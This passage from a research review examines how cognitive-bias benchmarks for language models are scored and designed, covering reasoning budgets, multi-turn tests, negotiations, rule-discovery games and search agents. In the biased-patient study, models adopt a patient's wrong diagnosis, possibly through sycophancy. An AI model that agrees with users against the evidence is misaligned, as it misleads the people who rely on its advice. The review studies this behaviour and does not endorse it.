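In the prospect-theory example, a player can take 100 coins or a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. Choosing the sure 100 counts as biased because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average. As with the disease problem, a single choice like this may only show a preference for certainty.

More detailed prompts reduced the overall share of biased answers only slightly, from 39 to 35 per cent. The share fell from 28 to 13 per cent on availability items (judging a risk by how easily an example comes to mind), but by the third level of detail it had risen from 33 to 48 per cent on overattribution items (explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances). Some of the more detailed prompts also asked for an objective or accurate answer, so detail was not the only thing that changed.

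*CogBias* has the strictest definition, a systematic and reproducible deviation from the correct answer in a task where that answer can be computed. Yet it combines four existing datasets, each with its own score, and most of the scores do not follow the definition:

| Family of biases | Questions | What the score measures | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Munich benchmark | Average shift from control to treatment, in points out of 100 | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
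| Information processing | Comparisons of two texts | Choices that depended on the order | 30% | 56% | 66% |
| Social | BBQ questions whose passages lack the answer | Correct answers ("cannot be determined") | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Response | Opinion questions | Choices of the first option | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

Unlike the BBQ questions, the opinion questions have no correct answer. The judgment items are scored against the model's own answer to the control version, which nobody has shown to be correct. The paper describes the judgment score as a plain average of shifts. Some biases should raise the answer and others should lower it, so we can't tell from GPT-4o mini's average of −4.3 whether its answers moved in the human direction.

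*CogBias* warns that the sizes of the four scores are not comparable, but it reports that all three models show the same order of bias, strongest for response questions and weakest for social questions. The response score's "position independence" measure gives a perfect 1 when a model picks the first option half the time. A model that chose at random would pick the first option only 36.8 per cent of the time and score 0.74.

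### Thinking budgets that models did not use

If a model's reasoning works like the slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists call System 2, bias should shrink as models reason longer. Kraishan tested this by varying how many reasoning tokens a model could generate.

The 30 items covered anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias, with five items for each. The seven models came from four families, each of which allowed a comparison with and without reasoning: two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 with reasoning on or off, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model answered each version of an item ten times at every setting, at temperature 1, for a total of 12,350 calls.

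Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The average numbers that the models actually used were quite different:

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
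| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the limit but never came close to the larger ones. OpenRouter converted the GPT-5.1 limits into a general effort level, so all three positive limits produced the same amount of reasoning. A study that reported only the requested limits would therefore have implied that GPT-5.1 used four different amounts of reasoning, when it used two. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not keep to the limits and reasoned even when the limit was zero. At the 1,024-token limit, 79 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's calls exceeded it. In Huang's moral dilemmas, models with reasoning switched on also often generated very little reasoning.

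Kraishan therefore used the actual token counts and left out the zero-limit calls to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Ignoring signs, the reasoning models' average score was 0.031 higher than their non-reasoning counterparts' (95 per cent interval −0.010 to 0.074). The reasoning models scored higher in all four families, but the difference could be due to chance. Within models, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias either, and GPT-5.1's score rose slightly when reasoning was on. These results cover only the amounts of reasoning the models used, which averaged at most about 3,400 tokens for any item and setting. In Claude, the cleanest case, the range was 0 to about 800 tokens.

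Knipper and colleagues found more benefit from reasoning than Kraishan did. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, gave biased answers in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B. The studies' definitions of bias may explain part of the difference in their results. Some of Knipper's questions, such as the one about the two surgeons, have an answer that a model can work out. Most of Kraishan's ask for a rating or an allocation, which has no correct answer to work out.

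Telling the models to restate every number reduced anchoring slightly, and seemed to reduce it more than extra reasoning did. The average anchoring score fell by only 0.015, from 0.163, but it fell on all five items and in five of the seven models. By chance, the score would fall on all five items about 3 per cent of the time, and would either fall on all five or rise on all five about 6 per cent of the time, so the result is a reason to run a larger test.

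The non-reasoning version of Qwen3 gave a raw quantity, such as a percentage, instead of an option number in 7.2 per cent of its replies, mostly on anchoring items. Kraishan discarded those replies. The scoring program also rejected numbers outside the range of the options, so "60" could not be scored as an option. A bare "10" is ambiguous, because on the 11-point list it could mean option 10, which is 90 per cent, or 10 per cent, which is option 2.

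### Five biases in the opposite direction

In Kraishan's results, only anchoring was in the human direction, and this was true of all seven models. Framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment and confirmation bias had negative average scores in all seven. Availability scores were negative in six models, but close to zero.

Each bias has only five items, which limits what these signs can show. Its 85 scores come from running 17 combinations of model and setting on those same items. Kraishan therefore tested the five item averages and found a reliable reversal only for framing. The averages for the loss-aversion items varied so much that the interval ran from −0.91 to 0.03.

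Kraishan offers two possible explanations. Training models to give answers that people prefer may have made them overcorrect for human biases. In the loss-aversion items, models may also tend to choose the gamble because they follow expected value. Either way, checking a model only for human-like biases would miss equally large shifts in the opposite direction.

There is a duller possibility. The same biases have positive averages in the benchmark from which Kraishan took the items:

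| Bias | Malberg and colleagues, 20 models | Kraishan, 7 models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Framing | 0.41 | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | 0.33 | −0.59 |
| Confirmation bias | 0.15 | −0.14 |
| Availability | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, and Kraishan does the reverse. Kraishan describes applying the benchmark's $k$ as specified, but a $k$ that makes a human-like bias positive in the first formula makes it negative in the second. Suppose a model rates a result 5 out of 7 when it reads the success rate (control) and 3 when it reads the failure rate (treatment), as a person might. With $k$ = 1, the benchmark's formula gives (5 − 3)/5 = 0.40, and Kraishan's gives (3 − 5)/6 = −0.33.

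This problem might not affect anchoring. The general form of the benchmark's formula measures how far each answer lies from a reference value, which could be the anchor. If so, a rise towards a high anchor would be positive in both formulas, which would explain why only anchoring kept its sign.

Neither paper settles the matter. Kraishan may have adjusted $k$ without mentioning it, but also tested newer models, averaged ten answers at temperature 1 instead of taking one at temperature 0, and used only five items per bias. Kraishan has released the scored data, so another researcher could check the signs. Until someone does, the reversal is weak evidence that models lean against human biases. The finding that longer reasoning didn't reduce bias is safer because it uses the size of the scores, not their sign.

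### When a lower score is not a better decision

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue against treating the least biased model as the best adviser, as these benchmarks encourage readers to do. They do not object to describing the biases of models, but they question the growing effort to remove them.

They first argue that a bias can be an error or a useful adaptation to circumstances. People choose a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate over one with a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two are mathematically identical. But a doctor may describe a treatment positively because it compares well with the alternatives, and the patient can reasonably rely on that description.

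The second argument is that a model without the bias is not neutral. If a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could swerve and hit one instead, staying on course would show a bias towards inaction, but swerving is a moral choice too. Whoever corrects a bias has to decide which answer should replace it, and Dentella and colleagues doubt that one decision can suit every culture and situation. As they see it, developers could either remove all the biases and accept logical consistency as the goal, or keep those that work well in practice, which requires someone to judge what "working well" means.

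Psychologists have long disagreed about how much of human bias is error. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* uses a mathematical theory of limited rationality to model how people would make numerical estimates if they made the best use of limited time and thought. On this view, someone who stops adjusting an estimate early may be sensibly trading accuracy for less effort. Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, add that studies of models often borrow a particular kind of set-up from psychology, and that this set-up itself affects how well people perform.

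It is harder to defend biases in models as a way of saving effort. If anchoring saved effort, it should weaken when a model reasons for longer. It did not in Kraishan's experiment, although the experiment covered only a narrow range of reasoning lengths.

The main reply to Dentella and colleagues is that some inconsistencies are faults by any standard. *CogBias* gives the example of a model that recommends an operation with a 90 per cent survival rate but advises against one with a 10 per cent mortality rate. If the patient and the operation are the same, at least one answer is bad advice, whether the patient is cautious or bold, and we can see this without deciding which answer is right.

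The doctor example from Dentella and colleagues is a good response to this, because a speaker's choice of words can carry information. If doctors tend to mention survival when a treatment compares well with the alternatives, the two descriptions give different evidence. An experimenter can remove this justification by telling the model that the wording was chosen at random, as Jhang did for the default options. Going by Malberg and colleagues' description, the framing items in the Munich benchmark include no such statement.

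The reply also applies only when a test's two versions are equivalent, and in several of the 30 tests they are not. In the risk-compensation test, a new rule makes a risky option safer, and the model counts as biased if it becomes more willing to take the risk. Most people would call that sensible, and the paper notes that some economists attribute the effect to rational behaviour. In the availability test, the treatment version mentions a recent example of an outcome, which is weak evidence that the outcome is common.

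Even on equivalent questions, consistency is not enough for good judgment. A model that always picked option 4 would get a perfect score on the framing items but be useless as an adviser. *CogBias* found a real trade-off between reducing bias and preserving general performance. It reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent by altering the models' internal computations as they ran. Random alterations also reduced it, and those designed to remove bias did only 1.6 per cent better. When *CogBias* targeted judgment biases in Qwen2.5 72B, the model's average performance on 25 other benchmarks fell by 19 percentage points.

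## Bias tests that run over several turns

The Munich benchmark puts every question in a fresh conversation and supplies everything the model needs to answer it. People seldom use chatbots that way. They may have sent several messages and formed a view of their own before they ask for a recommendation. A model may also work as an agent, a program that takes actions such as searching or buying. An agent chooses which evidence to look at, and the results of its earlier choices affect its later ones. Researchers have built longer tests to include some of these conditions, which single-shot tests leave out.

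### One message before the question

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, added a single message from a user. They tested nine biases from the Munich benchmark and had a language model write messages from imaginary users who each showed one of these biases. Three models then checked that each message clearly showed the intended bias. Pairing each tested bias with each user bias gave 81 combinations, with 300 scenarios for each, for a total of 24,300 prompts.

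Eight models, all from 2024, answered the control and treatment versions of each scenario with no earlier message, after a neutral message, and after a biased one. The neutral message made it possible to separate the effect of the user's bias from the effect of having any earlier message. The table gives the average absolute bias score for four of the models.

| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
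|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Six of the eight models scored 0.022 to 0.051 higher after a biased message than with no message. But a neutral message also raised the score in seven models, and in six the score was lower after the biased message than after the neutral one. Most of the increase therefore came from having an earlier message, not from the bias in it. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that models learned in training to resist openly stated bias. They did not test this explanation, and the pattern is uneven. In Llama 3.1 8B, the biased message lowered the score in 30.6 per cent of cases and raised it in 26.4 per cent.

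Users did not pass on their own biases to the models. A message that showed anchoring, for example, had no special effect on the model's anchoring. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, was the only bias that increased in all eight models, and it did so whichever bias the user showed.

As in the Munich study, a score that ignores direction also rises when answers become more erratic, so Llama's answers may have become more erratic rather than more biased. The paper also describes the scoring in two ways. The main text compares the answers to the control and treatment versions, while the appendix marks each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a key. The exact effect sizes are therefore uncertain.

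### A patient who has already decided

A stronger test gives the user a firm belief and lets the conversation continue. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, used 1,273 questions from a dataset based on the US medical licensing exam, and GPT-4o mini played the patient. An unbiased patient described the case in full, while a biased patient believed one of the exam's wrong answers and stressed the details that fit it, but still gave the rest. After three rounds, the model under test chose one of the four listed answers. The six models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, were already old when the study appeared.

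With the unbiased patient, the models' accuracy stayed within 6 points of their scores on the written exam questions. With the biased patient, it fell by 7.0 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 39.0 for GPT-3.5, which dropped from 64.0 to 25.0 per cent, the level of random guessing.

Between 47 and 81 per cent of the models' errors matched the patient's belief, compared with the 33 per cent that Zuo and colleagues expected by chance. That baseline is too low because GPT-4o mini had picked the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's belief, and a model under no pressure would also choose that answer more often than the other wrong ones. Errors made with the unbiased patient would be a better baseline, but the researchers scored those answers only as right or wrong.

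Another experiment helps to separate errors in the conversation from errors in the final diagnosis. The researchers gave the finished conversations to o1-mini, a reasoning model, to diagnose. It was right in 63.7 per cent of GPT-3.5's conversations with the biased patient, so these still contained much of the necessary information, which GPT-3.5 had used badly. But o1-mini was right in 78.5 per cent of those with the unbiased patient, so accuracy was about 15 points lower on the biased conversations even when a better model made the diagnosis. When o1-mini also conducted the conversations, the biased patient lowered its accuracy by only 2.1 points.

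Zuo and colleagues describe the effect as anchoring on the patient's own diagnosis, possibly strengthened by sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Their design can't separate the two. A useful control would present the same slanted account as a written case note with no patient to agree with.

Some of the accuracy that models lose over several turns may not reflect a cognitive bias. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on three clinical benchmarks and presented the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once. This reduced the models' accuracy and their ability to decline wrong suggestions by an average of up to 30 per cent. Models that had at first declined to answer later accepted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50 per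 cent. A model that switches this easily would accept a biased patient's diagnosis about as readily as a correct one.

### Haggling over a price

Takenami and colleagues simulated negotiations in which one model sold a product and another bought it. They took 161 products from a dataset of online bargaining and ran 322 negotiations in each condition. In the anchoring condition, they told the seller to open above its target price but did not specify a figure.

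They scored each deal by its utility to the buyer, which is 1 at the buyer's target price and 0 at the most the buyer should accept. In one negotiation over an apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550. The researchers set the buyer's limit seven tenths of the way between the two, at $2,244, so at a price of $p$ the buyer's utility is

$$u = \frac{2244 - p}{2244 - 1530}$$

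Without the instruction, the seller opened at $2,550 and they agreed on $2,150, which gave the buyer a utility of 0.13. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and they agreed on $2,450, for a utility of −0.29. The agents never saw the limit, so a negative score does not mean the buyer broke an instruction.

Anchoring lowered the buyer's average utility in all four models, by 0.37 to 0.63. Warning the buyer about the seller's tactic reduced the loss but did not remove it. Reasoning helped in some conditions. QwQ, which is built on Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 compared with Qwen2.5's 0.41, and it lost nothing when warned. Without a warning, o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o.

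The buyers did not consistently report more satisfaction on a questionnaire when they paid less. In 32 of 50 negotiations that the researchers read closely, the GPT-4o buyer reported more satisfaction after the anchored deal, although the price was higher. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyer saw talking the seller down from a higher opening offer as a success. People, too, are not always more satisfied when they get a better price.

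A high opening offer can also raise the price without distorting anyone's judgment. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found a correlation of 0.72 between the first offer and the final price, but its agents also tended to propose the midpoint of the last two offers. If the apartment's buyer opens at $1,530, the midpoint is $2,040 after an opening offer of $2,550 and $2,140 after one of $2,750, so a buyer who follows this rule pays $100 more. Telling the seller to use anchoring may also make it bargain harder throughout. Scripting the seller's later messages would prevent this, but the exchange would then hardly be a negotiation.

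### Confirmation bias as a series of actions

Questionnaires usually treat confirmation bias as a preference for evidence that supports a stated view, but in an agent it can be a habit of running only the tests that its current theory predicts will succeed. Wason studied this in 1960 by telling 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They proposed other sets of three numbers, learned whether each one fitted, and tried to name the rule. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" could discover that this guess was too narrow by trying 1, 2, 3, which fits the real rule but not the guess. Trying 8, 10, 12 wouldn't reveal this, because it fits both.

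Wason divided the number of tests that contradicted a person's guess by the number that fitted it, so two contradicting tests and eight fitting ones give a ratio of 0.25. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six people whose first announcement was correct and 0.24 for the others.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models a similar game with several hidden rules and up to 45 rounds. In each round, the model stated its guess and proposed three numbers to test. The researchers also tried a prompt that told the model to pick a property of its last test and construct the opposite.

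| Model | Rules found | Ratio | Rules found with the "opposites" prompt | Ratio with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | 16% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 33% | 0.50 | 36% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 |
| QwQ 32B | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 0.75 |

Every model mostly ran tests that fitted its own guess. Models with higher ratios tended to find more rules, but in all three sizes of Qwen3, switching reasoning on raised the success rate and lowered the ratio. Among the six models that reasoned, the "opposites" prompt and another borrowed from psychology raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent. Their effects on the other models were mixed.

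A low ratio is not always a mistake. Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that a test that fits the guess can refute it when the true rule is narrower. For example, one of Jhaveri and colleagues' rule sets includes both "all positive" and "all prime". Suppose the hidden rule is "all prime" and a model guesses "all positive". If the model tries 10, 8, 6, which fits its guess, the answer "no" refutes the guess. If it tries −5, 8, 6, which doesn't fit, the answer is also "no", but the guess predicted that, so the model doesn't learn that it is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's measure because most of their hidden rules are broad.

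Some evidence suggests the habit matters outside the game. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on the tests it had proposed under the "opposites" prompt, it solved 60 per cent of one set of competition mathematics problems within five retries, up from 33 per cent. The gains for Qwen3 32B were small and could be due to chance.

### The same bias in one prompt and in a search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, compared a bias in an agent that looks for evidence with the same bias in a model that receives all the evidence at once. They invented small collections of documents so that no model could already know the answers. One question asks who directed a fictional symposium in 2003. Three documents name the right person and two name the wrong one.

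The agent could make three tool calls, each to search the collection or open a document. Its first search always returned one document for each candidate and a neutral one, and only the order of the two candidates' documents varied. The anchoring effect is how much more often the agent named the wrong candidate when that candidate's document came first. In the comparison version, the prompt contained all five relevant documents in full. In a separate experiment on confirmation bias, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it.

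| Model | Anchoring when searching | Anchoring with all evidence supplied | Accuracy lost after the user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 points | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21.5 |

Across ten models, anchoring ranged from 7.6 to 66.0 points when the agent searched. When all the evidence was supplied, anchoring was detectable only in Qwen3-Next, so a single-prompt test would have found almost none of the bias.

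However, the two versions differ in the evidence available as well as in the chance to search. A model that sees all five documents can count three for one candidate and two for the other. An agent with three calls can search once and open one document for each candidate, which leaves a tie. Letting the order break a tie is a smaller fault than ignoring a majority. GLM-5's low figure also needs careful interpretation, because the model declined to choose in 89 per cent of its searches.

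The search records show where the errors arose. In the 58 trials where the wrong document came first and Opus 5 opened the right one, it never gave the wrong name. It gave the wrong name in 43 per cent of the trials where it did not open the right document. MiniMax gave the wrong name in 66 per cent of the trials where it did open the right document. After the user made a wrong suggestion, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly failed to find the opposing documents, Qwen3-Next often found them but did not open them, and GLM-5 opened them and still answered wrongly.

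Opening more evidence did not reliably help. When prompted to look for evidence against its leading answer, MiniMax opened opposing documents 7.0 points more often but was 10.5 points less accurate.

As with the biased patient, it is unclear why a user's suggestion affects the model, which may search selectively, trust the user or simply agree. Suggesting the correct answer generally improved accuracy, which fits all three explanations. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the model stated its own first guess before searching, as one would expect if the user mattered. But the models' guesses also differed from the users' in content and in how often they were right. The search tool also matches keywords, so an agent that types the suggested name, for whatever reason, will mostly find documents that mention it.

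Xiao and Yu also tested sunk cost, the tendency to continue with a failing course because one has already invested in it. They filled the agent's history with either ten invented steps that pursued a dead end or ten irrelevant steps of similar length. Qwen3-Next moved to a more productive line of search in 87 per cent of trials after the irrelevant steps and in 23.5 per cent after the dead end. For seven other models, the difference ranged from 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

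Attributing the same work to another assistant made no detectable difference. This agrees with the Munich benchmark, where it mattered little on average whether the model or someone else had made the poor decision. The models seem to respond to the dead end itself rather than to having made the investment, perhaps because the dead end suggests what to search for next.

### Choices with consequences

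In an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), people could spend money to reduce the electric shocks that another person received. *TPvG* (Zhang, Yu and Liu, 2026) adapted the experiment into text for 11 models. When a single question described the situation, the models kept £0.36 on average. When they decided trial by trial, they kept £7.28 on average. Nine of the 11 kept more than they had with the single question, and the other two, both Qwen models, kept nothing in either version.

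The single-turn version asked what the model would choose to do, while the repeated version asked how much it would spend on this trial, so some of the increase may come from asking for an amount. Comparing two repeated versions avoids this problem because both used the same question. Adding descriptions of the other person's hand moving after each shock lowered the average from £7.31 to £4.86, and GPT-4o's from £10.00 to £3.19.

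Zhang and colleagues report that people did the reverse, keeping more as the situation became more real. But their introduction gives the opposite human result, so the contrast is not yet reliable.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, isolated one part of learning from consequences by giving 20 models and 360 people the same gambles, described either by their odds or by a list of 20 or 100 past results. The lists made the models' choices less like those of someone maximising the average payoff and more like people's. This shift was large in conversational models and modest in reasoning models such as GPT-5.1. The lists moved people towards maximising the average payoff.

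The models read the whole list in one prompt, so they never acted on one result before seeing the next. The results in a list may also differ from the underlying odds. In one illustration, the list shows 15 wins in 20 for an option with a 70 per cent chance of winning, and a model that relies only on the list should use 75 per cent.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), five models repeatedly drew cards from four decks with different rewards and penalties, and received feedback after every choice. All of them outscored the human participants. Some favoured the good deck with rare penalties, and others favoured the good deck with frequent small penalties. As in GPT-3's bandit tasks, the higher scores came from choosing differently than people did. However, the game is a well-known psychological test, so the models may have learned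 in training which decks were good.

### People in conversation

Few of these longer tests compare models with people under the same conditions. Zuo and colleagues did not have doctors interview the biased patient, and Xiao and Yu did not give their search tasks to people. Published results from people who answered questionnaires are a poor substitute, because conversation changes people's biases too.

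Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make classic choices while talking to a chatbot. Before the choice, the chatbot asked them either simple yes-or-no questions or demanding ones that made them compare and remember several items. The researchers measured each bias with Cohen's $h$, a measure of the difference between two proportions. If half of one group picks an option, an $h$ of 0.2 means that about 60 per cent of the other group does, and an $h$ of 0.73 that about 83 per cent does.

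| Choice | Original questionnaire study | After a simple conversation | After a demanding conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variant of the disease problem | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Public transport, with or without a mention of sustainability | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Distance to a restaurant in miles or minutes | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Keeping the current budget allocation | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
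| Keeping the current college job | 1.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The demanding conversation strengthened the first two framing effects but not the preference for the status quo. If a model showed a framing effect of 0.7 on the disease problem after a similar conversation, it would look more than three times as biased as the people in the original study, but about as biased as the people who had talked to the chatbot.
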